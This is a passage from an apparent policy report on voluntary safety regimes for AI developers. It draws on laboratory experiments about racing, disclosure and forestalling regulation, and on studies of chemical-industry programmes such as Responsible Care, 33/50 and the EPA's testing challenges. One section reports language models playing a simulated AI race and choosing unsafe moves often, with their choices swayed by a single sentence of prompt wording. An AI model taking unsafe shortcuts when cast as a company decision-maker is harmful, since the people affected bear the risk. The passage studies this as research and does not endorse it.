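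The size of this response is uncertain. In another analysis that accounted for differences between pairs of players in their general level of unsafe play, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to the last move may therefore be due to certain pairs taking more risks throughout.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, which gave the paper its title. When both players had just played safe, each full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to do so again. The idea is still plausible. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest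 experiments in which people took greater risks when they had little chance of winning.

The researchers looked for both patterns after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading either as cause and effect. The experiment also had no group that played alone, so nobody can tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure.

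The players couldn't sign an agreement or pay for an outside test, so the experiment didn't directly test who joins a voluntary regime. It does suggest that if AI developers respond to each other as these players seem to have done, a holdout that visibly cuts corners could lead participants to abandon their own precautions. But the losing player in this game was never at risk from the winner's unsafe moves. In an industry where one company's accident could harm the others, a company would have more reason to urge a competitor to show restraint, and matching the competitor's risks would be more dangerous.

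### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for its Claude Opus 5. People chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. A researcher who used a single model as a stand-in for company executives could reach very different conclusions depending on the model.

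A language model can also match the human average without playing as people do. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54 per cent of the time. When Pham and colleagues built a statistical model to predict its moves, the rival's last move supplied 7 per cent of the predictive weight, compared with 48 per cent for people.

Claude Opus 5 also responded more strongly to the cap than people did. It played unsafe on nearly every turn with the 10 per cent cap and on almost none with the 90 per cent cap, whereas people hardly distinguished between the two higher caps and responded only modestly to the lowest. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. At its main settings, it predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time with the lowest cap, 98 per cent with the middle one and 2 per cent with the highest. Opus was closer than people to these predictions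 at the lowest and highest caps. To fit the human results, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the simulated players choose much more randomly. That fit is weak support for the theory, because enough randomness will move almost any model of a choice between two moves towards an even split.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the language models played. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive, in six versions from very cautious to very willing to gamble. Switching from the most cautious version to the one most willing to gamble raised the share of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to unsafe play. The sentence seems to have worked as an instruction about how to play rather than as a settled attitude to risk.

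The unsafe share of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, ranged from zero to about 33 per cent when Pham and colleagues changed only the story used to present the game. In a comprehension test, the model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about updating the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected earnings. The researchers gave this test only to Qwen, and the larger models may have understood the game far better.

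Even with better comprehension, the models would not be good evidence about firms. A language model has no shareholders and loses nothing real when the game wipes out its points, and one sentence can reverse its behaviour. The results are more useful to companies that plan to let such models make decisions than to people predicting what company directors will do.

### Hiding bad results

In theory, buyers' suspicion of silence pushes almost every firm to publish its safety results. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a simple game. A sender with private information decides whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acts on either the information or the sender's silence.

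Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure was only partial. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed, which helps to show where the theory failed. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average, so senders who hid bad news were not making a mistake.

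Hiding can be profitable even when only a minority of buyers are trusting. In the earlier example of firms whose products are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20, suppose that every firm has tested. Some buyers assume that a silent firm is average and pay it 60. Others work out that only the firms at 40 and 20 are silent, and pay 30. If half the buyers are of each kind, a silent firm receives 45 on average. The firm at 40 gains 5 by hiding its result and the firm at 20 gains 25, while the firm at 60 still does better by publishing. The firm at 40 gains from hiding as long as more than a third of buyers are trusting. Those buyers pay 60 for products worth 30 on average.

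In Dye's model, silent firms have the excuse that they may never have tested. The senders in this experiment did not need that excuse. A public list of tested firms would therefore achieve less than the model implies if buyers did not draw the right conclusion from a missing result. Publishing the result itself, or a plain warning that the firm has withheld it, would leave buyers less to work out.

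Receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be suspicious if they keep finding out what silence concealed. Ordinary buyers rarely get such feedback about safety. Someone who buys one car every ten years may never learn that its maker withheld a test, and a serious fault may never appear in that car. A company that buys software from hundreds of suppliers gets more feedback, because it sees many failures and can compare them with what each supplier disclosed. A voluntary regime could provide some of this feedback by publishing withheld results after a delay, although firms that expected this might refuse to join.

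### Modest programmes and support for a law

A pledge can influence voters and officials as well as buyers. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) set out two opposing predictions about how public support for a law changes when companies voluntarily adopt a contested practice, such as selling cage-free eggs. Support could fall because people think companies are already dealing with the problem. It could also rise, for instance if the companies show that the practice is affordable, as DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs did for regulators.

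The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* support the prediction that support for government regulation falls when firms regulate themselves, among voters, activists and government officials. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested each group separately and reached the activists with the help of Audubon, an American bird-conservation group.

The results for activists and officials are more surprising, because both groups presumably know more about environmental policy than the average voter and so seem more likely to dismiss a modest programme as too little. Activists also matter because most voters don't hear of a proposed law until someone organises a campaign. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms forestall a law by making such a campaign not worth the trouble. A drop in activists' enthusiasm would have the same effect and cost the firms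 less.

In the example of ten identical firms, four could stay out without harming anyone's chances. But the effect in these experiments was strongest when every company joined, so a single well-known holdout would weaken the other firms' protection. Those firms would have a reason to press it to join, and could also make joining easier by asking less of each member. An industry that mainly wants to avoid a law might therefore do better with an undemanding programme that everyone joins than with a strict one that half the firms refuse, even if the strict one made products safer.

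In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra noted evidence that consumers look mainly at price and do not care much about corporate responsibility, which weakens the idea that firms regulate themselves to attract customers. He suggested that stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move sharply, may be a case of forestalling because they may prevent a tax.

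Opinions formed in an experiment may not last in a political dispute, where people also hear opponents attack the programme. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, observes that advocates of regulation argue that companies' voluntary commitments are shallow and rarely more than greenwashing. People who hear that charge may want a law at least as much as they did before the programme began. The evidence is also limited. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, described the research on voluntary corporate efforts and public support for regulation as small but growing.

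Much of this evidence comes from environmental programmes and may not apply to AI, where people have less experience of what good voluntary conduct looks like. A useful experiment would describe a pledge like the White House accord to different groups of voters and officials, varying whether every developer had signed and whether outsiders checked the results. If an unchecked pledge reduced support for a law as much as a checked one, companies that wanted only to forestall regulation would have little reason to accept testing.

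### From players to companies

The participants in the forestalling experiments come closest to the people whose behaviour matters, the voters, activists and officials who demand laws. It remains doubtful whether survey answers predict votes, donations or officials' decisions months later. Receivers in the disclosure game are reasonable stand-ins for ordinary shoppers but poor ones for hospitals or airlines, which can employ specialists to ask why a supplier has published nothing. Senders may be less of a problem, because companies have more practice than the players at judging an audience, so there is little reason to expect them to reveal more bad news.

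The players in the race experiment least resemble the firms they represent. They spent about twenty minutes on the experiment and could win a prize of £2, and the screen labelled their options "safe" and "unsafe". A company seldom faces a choice in those terms. More often it decides whether another month of testing is worth the delay, and people inside the company disagree about how much safety the month would add. Its lawyers would also object to any record that it had knowingly chosen an unsafe option, which may make the company more careful or may only change what it writes down.

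Shareholders could push a developer towards racing or towards caution. Those who hold shares in only one developer may want it to win, while a pension fund that holds shares in several gains little when one overtakes another and loses if an accident damages them all. The experiments can't show which group would prevail, because their players don't answer to shareholders.

Companies that deal with each other for years can also negotiate, write contracts, set up a trade association and punish a competitor that breaks its word, none of which the players could do. This should make restraint easier than it was in the game. But each player saw the rival's last move and accumulated risk on the screen, whereas a company often has to guess how carefully a competitor is testing. If companies respond to what they believe their competitors are doing, a false rumour of corner-cutting could set off the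 same reaction as actual corner-cutting.

Laboratory results are most useful when a theory fails under conditions that ought to favour it. The disclosure game was simple and its senders had information to reveal, yet they still withheld bad news. A market with more complicated products and less feedback is unlikely to do better by itself, so a government should not count on buyers' suspicion to get every result disclosed. The 56 per cent unsafe share in the race experiment cannot be used to estimate how often AI companies would take risks, because a player with a 90 per cent chance of losing £2 faces a very different decision from a company with a small chance of causing a disaster.

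## Statistical studies of chemical plants inside and outside voluntary programmes

Since 1987, large American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the EPA, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare participants with non-participants, and they have done so most often for two programmes, Responsible Care and 33/50.

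Responsible Care is a code that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and that the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every member of the association must adopt the code, which contains more than 100 management practices but sets no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association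 had never expelled a company for falling short.

The EPA ran the 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It measured the cuts from 1988, so companies could count those they had made before the programme existed. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the agency invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined, about one in eight. The EPA could not enforce their pledges.

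Between 1990 and 1996, participants in the 33/50 programme cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59 per cent, while the other firms cut theirs by 43 per cent. The difference measures the programme's effect only if both groups would have cut by the same percentage without it.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose an industry has 100 plants of equal size. Without any programme, 50 dirty plants would each release 100 tonnes of pollution a year and 50 clean ones would each release 20. A voluntary programme cuts each member's pollution by a fifth. Most dirty plants join because they are under more pressure, and most clean ones stay out.

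| | Plants that join | Plants that stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty plants | 40, releasing 80 tonnes each | 10, releasing 100 tonnes each |
| Clean plants | 10, releasing 16 tonnes each | 40, releasing 20 tonnes each |
| Average release | 67.2 tonnes | 36 tonnes |

The average participant releases almost twice as much as the average holdout, although the programme works for every plant that joins.

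Comparing rates of improvement can produce the opposite mistake, making a useless programme look effective. Suppose the programme does nothing, but dirty plants are cutting their pollution by 10 per cent a year, because they still have cheap improvements to make, and clean plants by only 2 per cent. If the same plants join as before, participants' total pollution falls by 9.6 per cent and holdouts' by 6.4 per cent.

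A researcher who knows which plants started out dirty can compare them with each other. But plants also differ in ways that no database records, such as how much their managers care about pollution. Researchers can deal with these hidden differences by using an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join a programme but affects the outcome in no other way.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Membership covers the whole company, so Dow's plant in Louisiana joins too, although nothing has changed there.

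In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of plants with a sister plant under pressure belong to the programme, compared with 20 per cent of similar plants without one. The plants with a pressured sister release 4 tonnes less on average. The researcher attributes that difference to the extra 40 per cent that joined, so those plants must have cut their pollution by an average of 10 tonnes each, since 40 per cent of 10 is 4.

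The method fails if pressure in New Jersey affects Dow's Louisiana plant in any way other than through membership in Responsible Care. Dow might install the same new equipment at both plants, which would make Responsible Care look better than it is. Or it might move its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make the programme look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use several instruments and test whether they are consistent with each other, but no test can rule out every such effect.

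### Who joined

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. Large firms, firms that specialised in chemicals and well-known firms were more likely to belong. These firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also released more toxic chemicals than other firms of their size in the same line of business, and tended to work in the dirtier lines. King and Lenox caution that members may simply have reported their releases more accurately.

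Larger companies were also more likely to join 33/50. In Innes and Sam's sample of 325 manufacturing companies, participants had about 34,000 employees on average and the others about 5,000. Forty-two per cent of participants had faced enforcement action over air pollution in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10 per cent of the others. After adjusting for size and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that an earlier enforcement action raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

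They think these companies expected officials to treat them more leniently if they joined, and they find that officials did. They estimate that by 1995 participation had reduced the number of inspections at a company's plants by 37 per cent, the chance of any inspection in a given year by 26 per cent and the chance of enforcement action by 44 per cent. The EPA had said in 1992 that participation was "enforcement neutral".

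The evidence on enforcement is stronger than the evidence on inspections. Before any adjustment, enforcement actions more than doubled for plants outside the programme and rose by less than half for participants' plants. But average inspections per plant rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam explain that inspectors were concentrating more on large firms, so participants would have seen a bigger rise without the programme. This explanation is plausible, but it means the 37 per cent figure depends on how well the model adjusts for size.

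If participants did get gentler treatment, firms that stayed out were at a disadvantage that the EPA never announced. A safety regulator should be wary of offering the same reward, because it would give up some of its own checks in return for a promise it can't enforce.

Studies differ on whether pressure from environmental groups leads firms to join. Innes and Sam find that companies were more likely to join 33/50 if they operated in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. This fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues in which firms act voluntarily to keep campaigners from demanding a law. Delmas and Montes-Sancho, in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, find no such effect in Climate Challenge, a programme in which electric utilities promised the US Department of Energy that they would limit their greenhouse gases. The predictors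 of early joining were how often a state's members of Congress voted for environmental laws and how much a utility spent on dealing with regulators. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that the utilities cared more about heading off regulation than about pleasing environmental groups.

Earlier researchers had found that companies joined 33/50 partly to attract environmentally minded customers. Innes and Sam tested whether companies that sold directly to consumers were more likely to join and found no significant effect. They also disputed the charge that companies joined to claim credit for past cuts. In their sample, participants had cut their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, while companies that stayed out had cut theirs by 35.5 per cent. Participants may have joined because they had more left to cut.

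### What Responsible Care did to pollution

King and Lenox measured how much each firm improved from year to year between 1990 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Participants improved slightly more slowly than holdouts. When they compared each firm only with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That check relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

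After 1990, holdouts' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and participants' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. If it did, comparing participants with holdouts understates the programme's effect, because some of the benefit went to holdouts.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that King and Lenox's evidence was inconclusive, partly because it used unreliable figures for changes in output. A plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They used instrumental variables, and in an early version of their study, covering 2,735 plants, they found that joining the programme did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7 to 9 per cent.

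Their final estimates, from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, were worse. Joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so that increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. The difference between the two versions suggests that the exact figure depends on the sample and the method, but joining did not make the average plant cleaner in either version.

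A voluntary programme might increase pollution by shielding its participants from criticism. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen", since a company accused of carelessness can answer that it follows the industry's accepted practice. Campaigners and officials may then leave it alone, giving it less reason to invest in cleaner equipment. Responsible Care may still have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King find that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its system of self-regulation.

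### Accidents, and the arrival of outside auditors

Responsible Care also covers safety inside the plant, where the results look better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, counting accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, participants' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12. But after correcting for self-selection, they estimate that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

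Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument for programme membership was the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, which federal law was already forcing firms to cut. A firm with a large share gave up little by joining a programme that called for less pollution. They argue that this share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that captures fumes before they leave a plant does not stop workers falling or tanks exploding.

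The estimate of 2.99 is probably too high. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched participants' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66. The larger estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the model behind it implies something impossible. Without Responsible Care, according to the model, participants' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year, but 6.70 accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the code, even though these are a subset of all accidents.

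Both methods nonetheless point to fewer accidents, and there are good reasons why a voluntary code might do more for safety than for pollution. An accident raises a company's liability and insurance costs, while a release of an unregulated chemical may cost it nothing. Closer attention from managers can prevent some accidents, but cutting pollution often requires new equipment. Responsible Care was well suited to getting managers' attention because chief executives had to sign their companies' reports and could face criticism from their peers at regional meetings.

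Most of this evidence comes from before 2005, when the association began requiring participants to be certified by someone outside the industry. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared changes in emissions between 1996 and 2010 at 821 plants, some belonging to participants and some not. They found no discernible effect of certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

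Two things may explain the disappointing results. First, auditors under the new system certified only a company's management system and did not require any particular level of emissions, as is also the case under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Second, by the time auditing began, the law required companies outside the programme to do most of the same things as members. In a draft of the certification study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that government rules covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002.

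Other researchers had found that plants certified to ISO 14001 cut their pollution more than uncertified plants. The certified plants had chosen certification, whereas Responsible Care required it of all its participants at once. Better managers may be more likely to seek a certificate, and an audit may do less for a company that never wanted one.

### Rival findings on 33/50

Estimates of how much 33/50 reduced pollution range from nothing to almost half. Innes and Sam cite Khanna and Damon (1999), who estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by less than 19 per cent, and Vidovic and Khanna (2007), who argued that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. Innes and Sam also accounted for such changes, but studied a broader range of manufacturers. They estimate that by 1995 the programme had cut participants' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990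 level.

Between 70 and 85 per cent of that fall came in 1992, the first full year after the companies joined. A company can sometimes replace a solvent within months, but it may also have planned such a quick cut before joining. Innes and Sam correct for self-selection by modelling which companies would join, and the correction works only if their model accounts for such plans.

McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, studied what companies did to reduce pollution at about 12,000 plants. They used an early invitation to join the voluntary programme as their instrument. The EPA invited the largest polluters first, so early invitations were far from random, and they adjusted for each firm's 1990 emissions to account for this.

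While 33/50 lasted, participants were more likely than others to prevent pollution at its source, as the engineering company Eaton did when it set out to replace toxic solvents for cleaning metal parts. They were also more likely to recycle chemical waste, burn it for energy or treat it. These differences ranged from 9 to 35 per cent, depending on the method. After the programme ended, participants no longer did more than others to prevent pollution, but they still did more recycling, energy recovery and treatment. Over time they relied more on treatment, which the EPA considers the least desirable of these methods.

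McGuire and colleagues also cite Bi and Khanna (2012), who found no effect on emissions in the two years after the programme ended. Equipment and habits from a voluntary programme can thus remain after it ends without reducing pollution. The EPA had counted a tonne destroyed in an incinerator the same as a tonne never produced, which gave companies no reason to choose prevention.

### Late joiners and silent participants

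Averages over all participants can hide free riding by some of them. Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for electric utilities, had no penalties, and members could leave at any time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 133 utilities, of which 61 joined in March 1995, 21 joined later and 51 never joined. Participants as a whole did not reduce their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants, but the early joiners did.

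Before Climate Challenge began, late joiners had devoted a smaller share of their spending to environmental protection than the holdouts. They may have joined to avoid criticism. Nine months after the main signing, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit organisation, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined the programme, a complaint that a utility could answer by signing up.

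A typical utility that joined early would have cut its emissions from an estimated 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour in 1995 to 0.418 in 2000. This 38 per cent fall is surprisingly large for an industry whose power stations run for decades. Because there were only 21 late joiners, the study could have missed a moderate improvement among them. Its evidence that late joiners were already different before they joined is more convincing than its estimate of what they did later.

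WasteWise, an EPA programme launched in 1994, asked organisations to set goals for reducing waste and report their progress every year. Joining was free, and participants could advertise their membership whether or not they reported. Delmas and Keller (2005) state in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* that only about 20 per cent of participants reported their results in 1999.

Delmas and Keller asked participants why they had joined. Organisations were more likely to report if they wanted better relations with the EPA and advice on reducing waste, or if their chief executive supported the programme. They were less likely to report if they had joined because it was free. The EPA could see who had reported, so an organisation that wanted to impress the agency gained nothing by not reporting. The public could not easily check who had reported, and wanting a better public image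 made no significant difference to reporting.

Delmas and Keller also conclude that late entrants were more likely to free ride, but their evidence is weak. Only those that joined in 1999 reported significantly less, and many of them may not yet have had a year's results to report when the survey began in December 1999. The sample was also small. Of 947 participants, 106 replied, and 64 of those were reporting, a far higher share than in the programme as a whole.

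Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides (2008) combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to the trade publication EPOnline, they found that companies outside the programmes performed 7.7 per cent better than participants, and 24 per cent better than participants in programmes that relied on self-monitoring. Darnall said the lack of outside oversight let some participants free ride.

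Combining studies makes an average more precise, but it does not remove any self-selection bias that the original studies failed to correct. Programmes with outside monitoring may also attract different companies from those without it. The later research on Responsible Care is a better test of Darnall's explanation because the same programme added auditors partway through. Neither emissions nor accidents changed detectably after that. Auditors who check only a company's paperwork may not be enough to reduce either.

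### From pollution to safety testing

These studies agree most on which firms join. In both Responsible Care and 33/50, participants were larger than other firms and had more reason to fear bad publicity or a regulator. That fear does not depend on the kind of harm, so the same pattern could well appear in a safety-testing programme. Buyers and regulators should therefore not treat membership as a sign that a firm's products were already safer before it joined.

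The findings on what participants did after joining are harder to apply to safety testing. A programme to cut pollution succeeds if firms release less of it, but a testing programme can succeed by revealing that a product is dangerous, which makes the firm look worse at first. A firm can also run every test it promised and then ignore the results. A study of safety testing would have to measure the quality of the tests and what the firm changed because of them, and no simple count like tonnes released can measure either.

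Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's work suggests that Responsible Care reduced accidents, which are costly to the company itself, but not pollution. If so, voluntary testing should work best for faults that would cost the firm a great deal, and worst for harms to strangers who cannot trace them to the product.

Plants pollute continuously, so a year's figures provide some information about every plant. A firm that skips safety tests, however, may go many years without a serious accident and appear as careful as its competitors. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because theirs relied on elaborate reporting laws and on one of the most closely measured industries in the country.

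## Records of chemical programmes that asked firms for test data

Between 1998 and 2008 the EPA launched three voluntary programmes that asked chemical companies for safety data on their products, and the British government launched a fourth. These programmes are closer to voluntary safety testing than Responsible Care and 33/50, which asked companies to manage their plants better or pollute less. The agencies counted who promised data and who delivered it.

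### The High Production Volume Challenge

A chemical counts as high production volume if companies in the United States make or import at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) of it a year. In 2002 these chemicals made up more than 99 per cent of American chemical production and imports by volume, according to *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*. Yet in 1998 the EPA found that 43 per cent of them had no public data on any of six basic subjects, and only 7 per cent had data on all six. The subjects were poisoning from a single dose, the effects of repeated doses, harm to reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to aquatic life, and what happens to the chemical in the environment.

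The EPA invited companies to "sponsor" chemicals, alone or in groups called consortia. Sponsors agreed to take three steps:

1. They would summarise the studies that already existed.
2. They would submit a plan for filling any gaps, which the EPA would post online for 120 days of public comment.
3. They would run whatever tests were still needed and submit a final set of data, with all testing finished by the end of 2004.

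The data would support only a first screening for hazards, and sponsors did not have to report how people were exposed to the chemicals. The EPA said it might order tests on chemicals that had no sponsor under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals.

By July 2004 companies had sponsored 2,222 chemicals, according to the EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*. That total includes 363 chemicals not on the original list of 2,782. Of those on the list, 1,859 had sponsors, 352 fell outside the programme's scope and 571 had no sponsor. The EPA judged that companies no longer made or imported 241 of the 571 in large amounts, which left 330 "orphans".

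Three years later, 1,899 eligible chemicals (88 per cent) had sponsors and 265 were orphans. These figures come from *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007), an audit for Environmental Defense, a campaign group that had helped to launch the programme.

The list of sponsoring companies is less informative about who did the work. More than two dozen oil and gas companies are each listed with exactly 392 chemicals, evidently because they had joined the same consortium. They may have shared the cost fairly, but the list doesn't record who paid.

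### Old studies and new tests

Sponsors' plans drew on 11,601 existing studies, 59 per cent of which had never been published, so companies had tested their chemicals much more than the public knew. Three-quarters of the studies of short-term poisoning were unpublished, compared with half of the others, and the EPA suggested that there had been less interest in publishing the short-term studies. If so, a company may leave a harmless result unpublished simply because nobody has asked for it, whereas in the disclosure models a missing result suggests bad news.

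Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10 per cent of the required data points. Existing experiments would supply 50 to 60 per cent, and estimates would supply the remaining 30 to 40 per cent.

Many of the estimates relied on grouping similar chemicals. About 81 per cent of the chemicals in the plans belonged to such groups. If the chemicals in a group differ only in carbon chain length, for instance, a sponsor might test those with the shortest and longest chains and estimate the toxicity of the rest.

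This approach saves animals as well as money. Animal-welfare groups commented on 62 per cent of the plans, often to oppose a test. Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, note that the programme could have led to extensive animal testing, and that the EPA issued welfare guidelines only after the programme had begun. The small number of new tests therefore does not prove that sponsors were merely avoiding the cost.

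Sponsors seem to have relied too heavily on estimates and old studies. Environmental Defense and the EPA reviewed 404 plans between them, and for 83 per cent, at least one of the two thought more testing was or might be needed. Many sponsors then revised their plans, so the final data may have been better than the first drafts suggested.

### Late data and a slower route

By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, sponsors had made final submissions for 959 of the 1,899 chemicals, or 51 per cent. They had not made a first submission for 384. The EPA had only begun to check the final submissions, and had found gaps in at least two of the first five it assessed.

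Environmental Defense also graded the first submissions on a four-point scale, and the yearly average fell from 3.4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. A campaign group's grades are open to doubt, but this group had not set out to condemn the programme. Denison called the Challenge "incredibly successful" overall in the group's press release *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). Sponsors may have lost interest over time, or they may have left the hardest chemicals until last.

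Sponsors could also meet their commitments through a parallel international programme run by the chemical industry. At the start of 2000 none had done so. By July 2004, 851 chemicals were only in the international programme, many because their sponsors had switched. This concerned the EPA because the public could not see the international data until late in the process. By 2007 the agency had first submissions for 97 per cent of the chemicals in its own programme, compared with 52 per cent for the international one. Some of that delay was outside companies' control, since a government had to review each submission before it went further. Even so, a company that switched stayed on the list of sponsors while facing less public scrutiny.

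In 2005 trade associations started their own follow-up programme, inviting companies to sponsor 574 chemicals that had reached high volumes since the Challenge began. Companies sponsored 231 of them, or 40 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the original programme. One possible reason is that the newer chemicals had even less public data, so filling the gaps would have cost more. Another is that no government agency was running the programme.

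The threat of compulsory testing was weak. By mid-2007 the EPA had ordered tests on only 16 of the 265 orphan chemicals, and it was still proposing rules for the last 45 when Denison and Tracy wrote in support of them in *No orphan left behind* (2012).

### The children's programme and its three tiers

In December 2000 the EPA announced the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, a pilot to find out whether 23 chemicals endangered children. The agency had picked chemicals already detected in human tissue, food, water or air. By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 consortia had volunteered to sponsor 20 of them. The other three were not really refusals because, according to the EPA, one was a pesticide, which the Toxic Substances Control Act does not cover, and companies no longer produced the remaining two.

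The programme had three tiers, each more detailed than the last. At each tier, the sponsor would submit what it knew about the chemical's toxicity and children's exposure to it, with an assessment of the risk. A panel of experts would review the submission, and the EPA would then decide whether the next tier of tests was needed. The sponsor could refuse to do those tests, because it had committed to only one tier at a time.

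EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011) traces what happened to the 20 sponsored chemicals:

- For five, the sponsors never submitted the first tier.
- For two, they submitted it, but the EPA never decided whether it needed more.
- For six, the EPA decided that it had enough data.
- For seven, the EPA asked for further tests and the sponsors declined.

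All seven requests for further tests failed. Three concerned flame retardants that companies were taking off the market, so they had little reason to pay for more tests. The other four concerned benzene, toluene and two forms of xylene, all basic petrochemicals. The Inspector General gives no reason for those four refusals.

According to the EPA, the five first-tier submissions are missing because the agency stopped paying for the expert panels, and the sponsors chose not to submit their data rather than pay for the panels themselves.

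The EPA had chosen chemicals with plenty of existing data because it expected them to move through the tiers quickly. But neither the sponsors nor the EPA had a binding deadline. The sponsors of benzene and toluene took more than four years to submit the first tier, three years longer than the agency had expected, and the EPA took almost three years to respond on one of the flame retardants.

The Inspector General concluded that the EPA had shown it could not meet its goals for children's health with a voluntary programme. The report blamed poor design and the agency's decision not to use its legal power to order tests. The EPA agreed that the programme "was not a successful model".

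Some of the failures would have damaged a compulsory programme just as badly. The EPA never assessed the risks of the six chemicals for which it had enough data. It left out phthalates and bisphenol A, which were used in toys and baby bottles and worried scientists at the time. It also did little to publicise companies' contributions, so they missed one of the usual rewards for joining. One badly run pilot is weak evidence against voluntary programmes in general. But the seven refusals are harder to blame on how the EPA ran the pilot, since it had reviewed those chemicals and told the sponsors what it needed.

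### Nanomaterials in America and Britain

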